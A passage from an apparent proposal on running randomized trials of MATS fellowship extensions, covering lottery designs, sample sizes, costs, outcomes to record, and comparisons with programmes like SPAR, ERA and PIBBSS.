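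A stronger objection is that fellows need time to arrange visas and housing, and those who lose the draw need time to find something else. MATS should therefore hold the draw as early as it can. It could also give fellows who lose the draw a few weeks' pay, but a generous payment would turn the study into a comparison of short extensions with long ones.

### Six months or twelve, at random

MATS could also randomly choose who gets a second six months from the fellows who want it and are making reasonable progress. Fellows who weren't chosen would still get the standard extension.

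This design is the easiest to recruit for because it uses the fellows who continue instead of the few near the selection cutoff. If all 80 took part, each cohort would provide 40 fellows per group. If only half wanted a year, the study would take twice as long. The effect may also be smaller, since many fellows will publish within six months anyway. Detecting a rise from 75% to 85% would take about 250 fellows per group, or seven cohorts at full participation.

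The timing of the draw would change what MATS learns. A draw at the start would test a planned one-year extension, because fellows who know they have a year can choose a more ambitious project. A draw in month five would test a late top-up, since fellows could only continue their existing projects.

Money is the main obstacle to running a trial. Giving 40 fellows another 26 weeks at the Winter 2027 stipend would cost about $1.7 million per cohort, not counting compute, housing and staff. If MATS already plans to fund that many second terms, the trial would add little to its costs.

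Fellows whose projects are going well may reasonably object to losing support because of a draw. But nobody is promised a second term now, and MATS doesn't know whether extending a fellowship does more good than funding someone else. MATS could exempt a few fellows whose work would be dangerous or very wasteful to interrupt, as long as it chose them before the draw.

The lottery is the best test of whether extensions help, but randomly assigning their lengths would be more useful for deciding how long they should be. One year of the lottery, with 60 fellows per group, would estimate the effect to within about 16 percentage points either way. That range is wide, but the estimate wouldn't depend on guesses about selection, as current estimates do.

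### What to record

Since a count of papers misses some useful work, MATS could also record:

- the date of each fellow's first submission and whether they were the main author
- unpublished work, such as policy advice, software or security flaws reported in private
- jobs and grants that fellows applied for, as well as those they got
- paid work at fixed dates after the main phase, with safety jobs, PhDs, independent grants and further fellowships listed separately
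- hours of mentoring, and any support from elsewhere

It should also have outside experts rate each fellow's best piece of work without knowing who had an extension. Ratings contain more information than a yes-or-no count of papers. If the extension raised ratings by half a standard deviation, about 63 fellows per group would be enough to detect the difference.

Independent ratings would also help with a wider disagreement. In an online discussion about MATS's selection, a critic argued that recent fellows often couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Ryan Kidd replied that mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores had all improved. Both could be right, because the critic cared more about strategic judgement and Kidd was mostly describing technical ability. A study would need to measure both to cover the whole disagreement.

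In the same discussion, Kidd suggested a longitudinal study comparing the outcomes of several training programmes, including ERA and PIBBSS. He had been comparing MATS with SPAR, a remote programme that takes about three times as many people, allows part-time work and pays no stipend. He expected SPAR participants to have less research impact on average, but acknowledged there might be many confounders.

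Such a comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of an extension, because each programme attracts and admits different people. It would be more informative if programmes used the same outcomes, dates and definitions, and followed refused applicants as well as fellows. Researchers could compare more similar people by studying those who applied to several programmes and got into only one. Programmes with extensions could also pool their lotteries, so that none would have to wait six years for 350 fellows per group.
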